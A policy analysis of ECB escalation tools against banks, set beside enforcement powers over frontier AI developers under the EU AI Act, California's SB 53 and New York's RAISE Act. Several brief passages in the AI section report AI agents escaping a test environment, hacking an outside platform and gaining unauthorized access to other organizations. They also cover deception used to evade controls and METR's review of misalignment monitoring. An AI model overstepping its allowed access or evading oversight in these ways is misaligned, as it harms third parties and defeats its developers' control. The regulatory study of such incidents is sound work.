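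| Step | What the ECB does | Force or upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation or recommendation | Tells the bank what to correct and by when | Not binding |
| Binding decision | Orders the correction | A breach can lead to penalties |
| Added capital | Raises the bank's own capital requirement, usually in the annual review | Binding |
| Limits on business | Restricts activities or dividends, or requires the bank to sell a risky business | Binding |
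| Periodic penalty payment | Charges the bank for each day it remains in breach | 5% of average daily turnover, for up to six months |
| Sanction | Fines the bank for a past or continuing breach | 10% of annual turnover, or twice the gain from the breach |

The ECB doesn't have to take these steps in order. *Sanctions* (Machado, 2025), a blog post by a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, explains that the ECB can impose a sanction as a standalone measure or after other measures have failed.

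A 2013 EU regulation empowers the ECB to issue binding requirements when a bank's processes, capital and cash do not ensure that the bank manages and covers its risks soundly. A weak process can therefore justify a binding decision before the bank has lost any money. In its 2025 annual review of banks, the ECB used binding measures to address severe weaknesses found in on-site inspections and comparisons across banks. It also repeated that it was ready to use enforcement measures where banks had not corrected old deficiencies.

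In the same annual review, supervisors score each bank from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) and decide how much capital it must hold beyond the legal minimum. According to PwC Legal, the average score in the 2024 round was 2.6 and capital requirements averaged 15.6% of risk-weighted assets. The ECB announced in November that requirements would stay broadly stable for 2027 (ECB, 2026).

### Daily penalties and sanctions

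The two kinds of financial penalty have different purposes. A periodic penalty payment is an enforcement measure meant to make a bank comply, and the ECB can use such measures only against an ongoing breach. A sanction punishes the breach itself, and the ECB's web page *Sanctions* explains that the breach may already be over. A bank can stop a periodic penalty from growing by doing what the ECB ordered, but it can't avoid a sanction that way.

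The legal database Better Regulation reproduces the limits in the table above. Suppose a bank has an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day. The ECB could charge it at most €500,000 for each day of breach. Over six months, about 182 days, that adds up to €91 million, or about 2.5% of annual turnover. A fine based on turnover could reach €365 million, about four times as much. The daily penalty is also weaker than a growth limit like Wells Fargo's in that it stops after six months even if the bank still hasn't complied. The ECB would then have to take a further step.

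Periodic penalties are easier to impose than sanctions, though. For a sanction, supervisors must refer the case to an independent investigating unit, which examines the facts, hears the bank's objections and then prepares a complete draft decision. A periodic penalty doesn't involve this unit, according to *ECB’s enforcement framework* (Ugena, 2025), a presentation by a senior ECB lawyer speaking in a personal capacity. The bank still has the right to be heard and to see the file, and it can challenge the penalty before the EU's Court of Justice, which can change the amount.

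Ugena listed an "escalation ladder for institutions delaying corrective actions" among the main uses of periodic penalties. These penalties suit cases in which a bank has failed to hand over information or missed an agreed deadline for fixing its risk controls. Ugena acknowledged that they had played a limited role so far, but argued that the bank failures of March 2023 were a reason to use supervisory tools more actively.

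The ECB has a more developed method for setting sanctions. It classifies a breach by its impact and the degree of misconduct, according to Finadium's *ECB publishes guide on method of determining penalties for regulatory breaches*. For most breaches, it starts from an amount in a grid based on severity and the bank's size, or from a multiple of the bank's gain from the breach if it can work that out. For the most serious breaches, it starts from a percentage of annual turnover. It then adjusts the amount for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.

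In 2024, the ECB and the national authorities together imposed 182 penalties. About 77% were fines, which totaled €27.9 million and averaged roughly €200,000. The largest was a €10.4 million ECB fine on a large bank for a severe breach, and without it the average falls to about €126,000. These averages understate what a large bank might pay, since they include small banks, and nearly half of all the penalties came from proceedings against individuals. Machado attributed supervisors' historical caution about sanctions to the difficulty of building a culture in which banks routinely follow the rules, and said supervisors were increasingly determined to use all their tools.

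The ECB can't sanction every breach itself. If a bank has broken national law, the ECB must ask the national authority to open proceedings. National authorities opened 24 proceedings at its request in 2024. According to the ECB, the authorities conducted 370 proceedings in 2025 and completed 66% of them. Of the completed proceedings, 89% ended in a penalty or a request for a national authority to open proceedings. These figures exclude periodic penalties.

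### The climate-risk case

The ECB's best-documented use of the whole ladder was on climate and environmental risks. A bank may lose money, for example, if floods damage the property that secures its mortgages or if new carbon rules ruin a borrower. The ECB wanted each bank to begin with a materiality assessment, which identifies which of these risks could seriously affect the bank.

The ECB began discussing the subject with banks in 2019, according to Ugena, and then became steadily more demanding:

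1. In 2020, it published a guide explaining how it expected banks to manage and disclose these risks.
2. In 2022, it ran a climate stress test and compared practices across banks, which revealed shortcomings.
3. It sent feedback letters to all the large banks that year, giving each bank its own series of staggered deadlines.
4. It issued binding decisions to banks that missed those deadlines. Each decision set a new deadline and provided for a daily penalty if the bank missed that one too.
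5. It imposed penalties on banks that were still late.

Central Banking's *Lawsuits looming against ECB's climate policy, expert says* reported that the ECB had issued 31 binding decisions carrying potential daily penalties. In November 2025, the ECB announced a penalty against the Spanish bank ABANCA (ECB, 2025). This was its first financial penalty over environmental requirements, according to Central Banking's *ECB fines Spanish bank for not complying with climate rules*. Three months later, the ECB announced a much larger penalty against Crédit Agricole of France (ECB, 2026). Both banks had failed to complete an adequate materiality assessment on time.

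| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | December 1, 2023 | February 8, 2024 |
| Deadline | March 31, 2024 | May 31, 2024 |
| Full days in breach | 65 | 75 |
| Total penalty | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Average per day | About €2,887 | About €100,681 |
| Announcement | November 10, 2025 | February 13, 2026 |

Crédit Agricole's penalty of €7.55 million over 75 days averages about €100,681 a day. If the daily rate was constant, the bank owed about €3 million after 30 days and would have owed about €10.6 million after 105.

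The binding decisions warned the banks that a penalty would accrue, but the total could not have been known in advance because it depended partly on how long each bank took to comply. The ECB also takes into account the seriousness of the breach and the bank's daily turnover. Neither announcement indicates whether the earlier decision had set a daily rate.

Both penalties were far below the legal maximum. Crédit Agricole's charge of €100,681 a day would reach the 5% limit only for a bank with an annual turnover of about €735 million, and Crédit Agricole's turnover is many times larger. ABANCA's daily charge would reach the limit only for a bank with an annual turnover of about €21 million. The money alone probably didn't put heavy pressure on either bank.

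The penalties also came late. If the days of breach ran without interruption from the deadline, ABANCA complied in early June 2024 and Crédit Agricole in mid-August. The ECB announced their penalties about 17 and 18 months later, respectively. By then the penalties could only show other banks that the ECB was serious, and any effect on the two banks themselves must have come from the earlier warning.

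That warning may have worked well. Both banks had missed the deadlines in their feedback letters, but after receiving binding decisions they finished within about 11 weeks of the new deadlines. If most of the other banks with binding decisions met their deadlines, the warning was even more effective. The case doesn't show how much the threatened penalty contributed, because the banks also faced a binding order for the first time and had already had years to prepare. A materiality assessment is also mainly analysis, which a bank can complete much faster than it can replace its computer systems or retrain its branch staff.

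Courts may still test the legal basis for the penalties. René Smits, an emeritus law professor, told *Central Banking* that banks might already be suing the ECB over its climate policy.

### The auditors' criticism

The ECB was less forceful about the more traditional risk that borrowers won't repay their loans. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined how the ECB supervised this risk in a special report published on May 12, 2023. The auditors studied 10 banks with large amounts of bad loans in the 2021 annual review, according to Agence Europe's *ECB must do better job of monitoring credit risk exposure*.

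The European Court of Auditors' main criticisms in *ECB supervision of banks’ credit risk needs improvement* concerned escalation and capital. It found that the ECB had not escalated its measures sufficiently when banks' management of credit risk remained weak. The ECB also chose each bank's extra capital requirement from a range set for its level of risk, but consistently chose the bottom of the range for the riskiest banks. A lower-risk bank could therefore end up with a higher requirement than a riskier one, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB’s management of bank credit risk* (2023). The auditors also found that the ECB took too long over capital decisions and was sometimes short of supervisory staff.

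Because the ranges overlap, a less risky bank can face a higher requirement than a riskier one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the range is 2% to 3.25% for moderately risky banks and 3% to 4% for the riskiest. A moderately risky bank at the top of its range must hold an extra 3.25%, while one of the riskiest banks, at the bottom of its range, must hold only 3%. If the second bank improved just enough to move into the lower group and supervisors placed it near the top of that range, its requirement would not fall.

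In comments on the auditors' report dated March 27, 2023, ECB (2023) accepted that it could have used its existing powers differently. But it considered its approach to bad loans the most efficient and effective, because bad loans had fallen and banks had set aside more money to cover them since it published that approach. It also defended its method for setting capital requirements.

This reply only partly answers the criticism. Bad loans can fall because a bank sells them or because the economy improves, even if the bank is no better at choosing borrowers. A general improvement also reveals little about the banks where weaknesses persisted. But the auditors chose banks with many bad loans, so their sample can't show how the ECB treated a typical bank.

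The ECB also commissioned an external review of its supervisory process, which reported in 2023, and then began a program of reforms. PwC Legal listed more effective escalation among the aims of the reformed annual review, which was due to be fully in place by 2026. Andrea Enria, who led ECB supervision during the period that the auditors studied, made a similar argument in a 2025 speech. According to the Systemic Risk Centre's summary (2025), he included a "bias to action" among the conditions for effective supervision and said that supervisors should first try to persuade a bank with clear evidence, then escalate in a structured way if the bank is unwilling or unable to act.

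### 12,000 open measures

The large banks had about 12,000 outstanding measures at the end of 2025, or around 100 each. Narring and colleagues attribute this total to a gradual increase, but they also report that supervisors closed 1,200 more measures than they created in 2025. If both figures use the same definitions, the total fell during 2025 from about 13,200. By August 2026 it had fallen by another 600, to roughly 11,400.

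Narring and colleagues do not say how many measures are overdue, though that number would be more informative. The ECB has called timely remediation one of its key priorities, and a count of overdue measures by severity and age would help outsiders judge whether it is succeeding.

Under a "tiered approach" adopted in 2025, the ECB lets banks close low-severity measures themselves. A bank no longer has to send documents proving that it has corrected the finding, and supervisors don't check the work. The ECB is extending this treatment to measures on the internal models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements, for which it had still required confirmation from a bank's internal auditors or model validators. It also intends to issue fewer low-severity measures.

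In October 2026, the ECB was due to begin a one-off "refocusing exercise" to review all open measures. Supervisors would consider each measure's severity, age and relevance to the bank's soundness, the bank's progress in correcting the problem, and whether they were likely to need to intervene again. They could then simplify or stop their follow-up of less important findings. Banks would remain responsible for correcting every finding, including those that supervisors no longer followed.

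The ECB presents these changes as a way to escalate more forcefully where it matters. That is plausible, because a team tracking 100 measures at one bank has little time to build a case for a binding decision on the worst of them. But relaxing the follow-up is easier than confronting banks, which the promised escalation will require. As at the Federal Reserve, the total number of measures can fall even if supervisors don't escalate, so the number of binding decisions on severe, long-overdue findings would be a better test of whether they do.

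Much also depends on whether supervisors grade severity correctly. If they underrated a weakness, as examiners did with Wells Fargo's sales practices, the bank could close the measure without an outside check. Occasionally checking a random sample of the measures that banks closed themselves would show how often this happened, and would take much less work than checking them all.

### Three differences from the US approach

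In its climate decisions, the ECB told banks before the deadline that each late day could add to a penalty. US law also allows daily fines for breaching an order, but the OCC generally decides what to do after a bank has failed to comply, and it has dropped the policy stating that large banks could face growth limits. The ECB's method makes delay costly from the first day without requiring supervisors to start a new case. The penalty is still not automatic, because officials must decide the final amount, and in the two climate cases the banks waited well over a year for the result.

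The ECB can put pressure on a bank by raising its capital requirement. It sets an individual requirement for every large bank each year, so it can do this as part of its normal work. The OCC can also set a higher requirement for a particular bank, but it treats this as a separate enforcement action. An increase can be expensive for the bank. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the ECB raises its requirement by a quarter of a percentage point. The bank must fund another €250 million with shareholders' money instead of debt. If that money costs 8 percentage points more a year than debt, the bank loses €20 million a year until the ECB lowers the requirement. That annual loss is far more than Crédit Agricole's penalty.

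Extra capital also protects depositors while the weakness remains. But a higher capital requirement may have little effect on a bank that already holds much more capital than it needs, and it doesn't specify what managers should fix. It works best alongside a binding decision that does. The auditors' findings suggest that supervisors may hesitate to make full use of higher requirements against the riskiest banks, perhaps because those banks find it hardest to raise new capital.

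The ECB normally keeps its binding decisions confidential, whereas a published US order lets the public read what a bank has to correct while the bank is still correcting it. The ECB's announcement about ABANCA came more than 23 months after the binding decision, when the breach was long over. The ECB publishes penalties with the bank's name unless this would cause "disproportionate damage", according to the law firm Dillon Eustace's *European Central Bank Pecuniary Charges* (2020).

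The ECB publishes the additional capital requirements of most large banks every year, whereas US supervisors keep their ratings secret. Investors in a European bank can therefore often see that supervisors consider it riskier than its peers, but they may not learn which weakness the ECB ordered the bank to correct unless it misses the deadline.

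## What regulators can now do when an AI developer falls short

The main laws that set safety duties for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under the EU law, officials can inspect a model, demand changes and take it off the market. The two state laws mostly require developers to publish safety documents and report incidents, and New York's does not take effect until January 1, 2027. None of the three provides for routine examinations like those bank supervisors conduct, which end in written findings of problems the company must correct.

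### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. Developers must notify the Commission about these models and assess and reduce their risks. These duties began on August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to its publication *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

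The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not delay that date. It also left the maximum fine unchanged, as shown in the European Commission's *Article 101*, which uses the amended text. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market before August 2025 comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. That exemption matters less each month because developers replace their leading models quickly.

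The steps run roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office talks to the developer in a "technical compliance dialogue". It calls these talks its first tool of choice, and it planned to continue or intensify them after August 2026.
2. The Commission sends a formal request for information under Article 91 of the Act.
3. If the answers do not settle whether the developer is complying, or if a possible systemic risk needs investigating, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
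4. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before it asks for changes. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.
5. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. To request a risk reduction, it needs an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern.
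6. The Commission can fine the developer under Article 101.

The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with a "request" under Article 93, although the word suggests that compliance is optional. It can also fine one that withholds access to a model or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. An MRA, by contrast, is worded as an order but has little legal force of its own.

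An evaluation could go as deep as a bank examination. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, including access to source code and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Each demand must specify the access required and set a time limit. The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

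The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must first consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. A developer may object to an expert, but the objection is a ground for ending the appointment only if the developer clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

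The regulation gives the Commission an emergency power similar to a US bank regulator's temporary cease-and-desist order. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order interim measures on initial evidence of an infringement. It can keep a model off the market, and it does not have to open proceedings for a fine first.

Before it can fine a developer, the Commission must open proceedings and send the developer "preliminary findings". These are more like the charges in a contested OCC case than a supervisory finding. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing, a week longer than a bank has to object under 12 CFR 30. It may also ask to see the evidence. The Commission must close the case if it finds no grounds for a fine, but can reopen it if the developer's corrections don't work or the developer breaks a binding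 commitment.

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The ECB can fine a bank up to 10% of its turnover. It can also charge a bank a daily rate for missing a deadline, but Article 101 sets no such rate for developers. The Commission considers how long an infringement lasted when it sets a fine, but a developer can't work out in advance how much another month of delay would add.

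Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the EU's powers took effect, ranked them among the most far-reaching that any government had claimed over frontier AI. That describes the law fairly, but the powers' practical effect will depend on whether the Commission goes beyond asking questions.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler described the Commission's approach before August as very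 cooperative.

The Commission confirmed on September 1 that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Some of its questions were about the safety of the most advanced models. Others were about copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data.

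In October, the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarized the original report, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Over the summer, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

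Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One possible obstacle is that the Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and OpenAI's agent escaped from a test. If courts read the exemption broadly, the Commission will have the least power over the newest models, which developers use internally before they sell them.

On November 16, the AI Office briefed its advisory forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December, the Commission was publicly known to have used only one of its formal powers over general-purpose models, the power to request information. Four months is too short a time to call this timid, given that the OCC allows itself 180 days from the start of a review just to propose an enforcement action.

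The Commission can also act against AI companies under other laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, after manipulated sexual images appeared there. The investigation concerns X's Grok tool, but that law regulates X as a platform and sets no general safety standard for the model behind Grok.

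### California's SB 53

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted in 2025, the law requires each of them to:

- publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and follow it;
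- publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally;
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Under California's SB 53, only the state attorney general can sue AI developers for civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under the law but can't fine anyone. SB 53 gives neither office the power to examine developers routinely or order them to correct a problem.

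The duty to follow the framework turns a company's own promises into legal obligations. A bank's commitment in an MRA is similar, but examiners judge whether it is adequate, whereas an AI developer writes its framework alone. The developer may also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

To act, the attorney general must also learn that a developer has broken a promise. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who report serious dangers, but Wells Fargo's employees reported sales abuses to a hotline for years before anyone outside the bank acted.

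### New York's RAISE Act and the Department of Financial Services

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, is much closer to California's law. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports and defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

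The largest difference is the regulator, a new office for frontier AI that New York is setting up within its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and closed Signature Bank. The original bill would have let the state attorney general see developers' unredacted safety protocols. Under the final law, developers send their safety reports to the new office instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office must also give developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents.

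*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that DFS can write rules to carry out the law. Officials who know the industry can therefore make the duties more precise without returning to the legislature, a flexibility that California lacks. But law firms' summaries of the Act describe no power to examine a developer or order a correction, both of which DFS can do with banks. DFS can use rules to fill in the details of duties the Act creates, but a rule that gave it a new power to inspect would invite a lawsuit.

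The law firm Davis Polk says the new office enforces certain provisions against large developers and the attorney general enforces others. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* puts the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The duty to report incidents may also miss some serious ones. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the events that count as critical safety incidents, including these:

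- a catastrophic risk that materializes;
- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If an agent broke out of a test and hacked another company without injuring anyone, the incident would probably have to meet the third description to be reportable, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it did. Bank examiners depend less on such reports because they can look for problems that a bank has decided are too minor to mention.

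### One broken promise under each law

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion promises in its framework that outsiders will test each new model before release. It then skips the test to meet a launch date. No harm follows, and the company says it will do better next time.

Under the EU law, the AI Office could raise the matter in a dialogue, demand the testing records and, if the answers were unsatisfactory, evaluate the model. If the developer had breached its duty to assess risks, the Commission could request a proper assessment. If the developer refused, the Commission could fine it up to the equivalent of $600 million.

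California's attorney general could sue the developer for not following its framework. The penalty for one violation would be at most $1 million, which this company earns in about 26 minutes, and paying it would not oblige the company to run the missing test. From January 2027, New York could penalize the same conduct. Its penalty for a second violation would be higher, but still very small for a company of this size. The OCC's 2016 fine on Wells Fargo was also small for the bank, but it came with an order to repair the weaknesses.

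Publicity might affect a developer more than the penalty would. Customers and investors may care that a state has caught a developer breaking a safety promise, just as depositors react to a published enforcement order. But that would require a successful investigation, and the state laws create no routine way to start one.

### The powers beside the banking steps

| Banking step | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
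|---|---|---|---|
| Routine examination | None; the Commission can evaluate a model if it has a reason | None | None evident |
| Supervisory observation | Technical compliance dialogue | None | None evident |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | None; a request to comply under Article 93 comes closest | None | None evident |
| Memorandum of understanding | Code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily | The developer's own framework, though a breach can bring a penalty | The same |
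| Consent order | Commitments that the Commission makes binding | None | None evident |
| Cease-and-desist order | Request for measures; interim measures in an emergency | None | None evident |
| Civil money penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, then $3 million |
| Restriction of business | Limits on offering a model in the EU | None | None evident |
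| Closure | Withdrawal or recall of a model, though the company stays open | None | None evident |

The lack of routine examination is the most serious gap, because the other steps depend on what the regulator knows. Bank examiners come on a regular schedule, whether or not anything seems wrong. The Commission needs a reason to evaluate a model and must rely on developers' answers, incident reports and tips to find one. Mätzler notes, however, that the Commission's AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other firms' models.

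The AI Office also has few options between a conversation and a formal demand. In a compliance dialogue, it can tell a developer that its testing is weak, but it can't bind the developer to fix the problem by a certain date. A request under Article 93 can do that, and it may not require an evaluation first if the breach of duty is clear. But such a request is a formal step by the Commission, backed by a possible fine, and officials are unlikely to take it over an ordinary defect in one company's procedures. Bank supervisors handle thousands of such defects through MRAs.

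None of the three laws creates a public record of the weaknesses a regulator has raised and the developer has not yet corrected. GAO could estimate how long bank findings stay open only because the agencies had kept dated records. The AI Office has held compliance dialogues since 2025, but outsiders can't tell how many concerns it has raised or whether developers have dealt with them. If officials don't keep such records internally either, a developer could promise the same fix every year without anyone noticing.

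Finally, the Commission has few ways to limit a developer's activities without disrupting its customers. It can restrict a model's availability, for instance to certain users, which is milder than withdrawing the model. But businesses build products on these models, so even a partial restriction could harm companies that have done nothing wrong. The Federal Reserve's asset limit let Wells Fargo keep serving its customers while making delay expensive for the bank. A comparable measure for an AI developer might restrict how it uses an unreleased model in its own research. The Commission could perhaps demand this to reduce a systemic risk, but it has not tried, and the exemption for research before release might prevent such a demand.

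### A critical review with no duty to correct

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In that part, Anthropic argued that misalignment, meaning that its models might pursue aims it did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Material that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

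Bank examiners with similar doubts about a bank could write an MRA if the weakness met the legal test. METR could only publish its opinion, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. This improved what METR could see, but the announcement was not a reply to the review and did not commit Anthropic to correcting the weaknesses that METR identified.

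Companies sometimes act on outside criticism without being forced to. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version and prepared an updated review to match. But METR would have had no further step to take if Anthropic had disagreed, or had agreed and then done nothing.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The blogger SE Gyges rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

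The strongest objection is that METR lacks authority, since Anthropic gives it access by choice, while a national bank can't refuse access to OCC examiners. Closeness between examiners and the firms they examine is a problem in banking too, even though lead supervisors rotate. But Gyges undervalues publication in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. Anyone could read METR's criticism of Anthropic as soon as METR released it, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could not read its examiners' findings.

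Anthropic can still limit how much the public learns. On November 5, METR published two further assessments based on its new access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

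A UK House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the missing evidence. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The European Commission is in a stronger position. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it could demand the same evidence if it needed it to judge whether Anthropic was complying with the Act, and it could fine the company for refusing.

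## Designing an escalation ladder for AI developers

The theory behind escalation ladders is responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992. Its central idea is the enforcement pyramid. Regulators deal with most firms at the wide base, where they rely on persuasion, and move up toward warnings, fines and the loss of a license only when milder steps fail. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes this as arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years.

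Like a bank supervisor, a regulator using an escalation ladder starts with mild measures, both to save its resources and because punishment offends managers who want to obey the law. But firms that obey only when it serves their interests will take advantage of an agency that only persuades. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite therefore favored enforcement that is "contingently tough and forgiving". The regulator cooperates while the firm does, gets tougher if the firm cheats, and eases off once the firm reforms.

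An escalation ladder works only if firms believe the regulator would use the upper steps. Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls in the Second World War, concluded that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the evaders was credible. Braithwaite similarly argues in *Responsive regulation* that firms are more willing to solve problems at the lower steps when they can see that the regulator is able to escalate.

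*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) discusses the pyramid alongside several other theories of enforcement, including a "target-analytic" approach that responds to the kind of organization at fault. A firm may miss a deadline because nobody there knows how to do the work, as may have been true of Wells Fargo before it changed its managers. Threats will work less well on that firm than on one that has decided delay is cheaper than complying.

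### A simple model of delay

Consider a firm that has received a finding and decides each month whether to correct the weakness or wait. Waiting saves money, but the regulator may escalate during the month. A firm that cares only about money will wait as long as:

monthly saving from delay > monthly chance of escalation × cost of escalation

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Monthly saving | Monthly chance of escalation | Cost of escalation | Expected monthly cost | Does the firm wait? |
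|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant regulator | $2 million | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | Yes |
| More willing regulator | $2 million | 15% | $20 million | $3 million | No |
| Costlier step | $2 million | 5% | $60 million | $3 million | No |
| Small but certain fine | $2 million | 100% | $1 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Drastic step, hardly ever used | $2 million | 0.05% | $2 billion | $1 million | Yes |

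The firm facing the hesitant regulator saves $2 million a month by waiting and expects to lose $1 million (5% of $20 million), so it waits. Its chance of getting through a whole year without escalation is 54% (0.95^12), compared with 14% under the more willing regulator.

The certain fine fails because it is smaller than the saving. California's $1 million maximum for one violation has this problem. The drastic step costs the firm 100 times as much as the hesitant regulator's step but exerts the same pressure, because the regulator is almost never willing to use it. A regulator in that position would gain more from a moderate step it was willing to take than from a higher maximum penalty.

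The chance that a regulator escalates a weakness depends on whether it knows about the weakness and is willing to act. If officials know of half of all weaknesses and act on a tenth of those in any month, a given weakness has a 5% chance of being escalated that month. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners knew about most of its weaknesses but hesitated to act. A regulator with nobody inside an AI developer would often not know about the developer's weaknesses.

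If a firm expects nothing to happen before a June 30 deadline and near-certain escalation afterward, it will finish fixing the problem in late June. The deadline gets the problem fixed, but the danger lasts until then because the firm uses all the time it has.

The model leaves out conscience, reputation and incompetence. It also treats the benefit of delay as cost savings, whereas a frontier developer that skips a test may mainly want to stay ahead of its rivals. If a month's lead is worth $200 million, a $20 million penalty will not deter the developer, even if the penalty is certain. A limit on using the untested AI model would work better because it takes away the lead.

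### Who has proposed what

Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes bank-style supervision for AI developers. The law would forbid unsupervised developers from some activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Officials would receive regular reports, read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. They would begin by giving informal guidance and spreading good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a model's deployment, require changes to it or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's license.

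Wills acknowledges that officials with this much discretion may use it arbitrarily or defer to companies that could offer them much higher salaries. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore accepts supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal is important enough to justify those risks. It concludes that frontier AI meets both conditions.

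Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, focus on whom to regulate. They would regulate companies instead of individual models, for example those that spend at least $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next.

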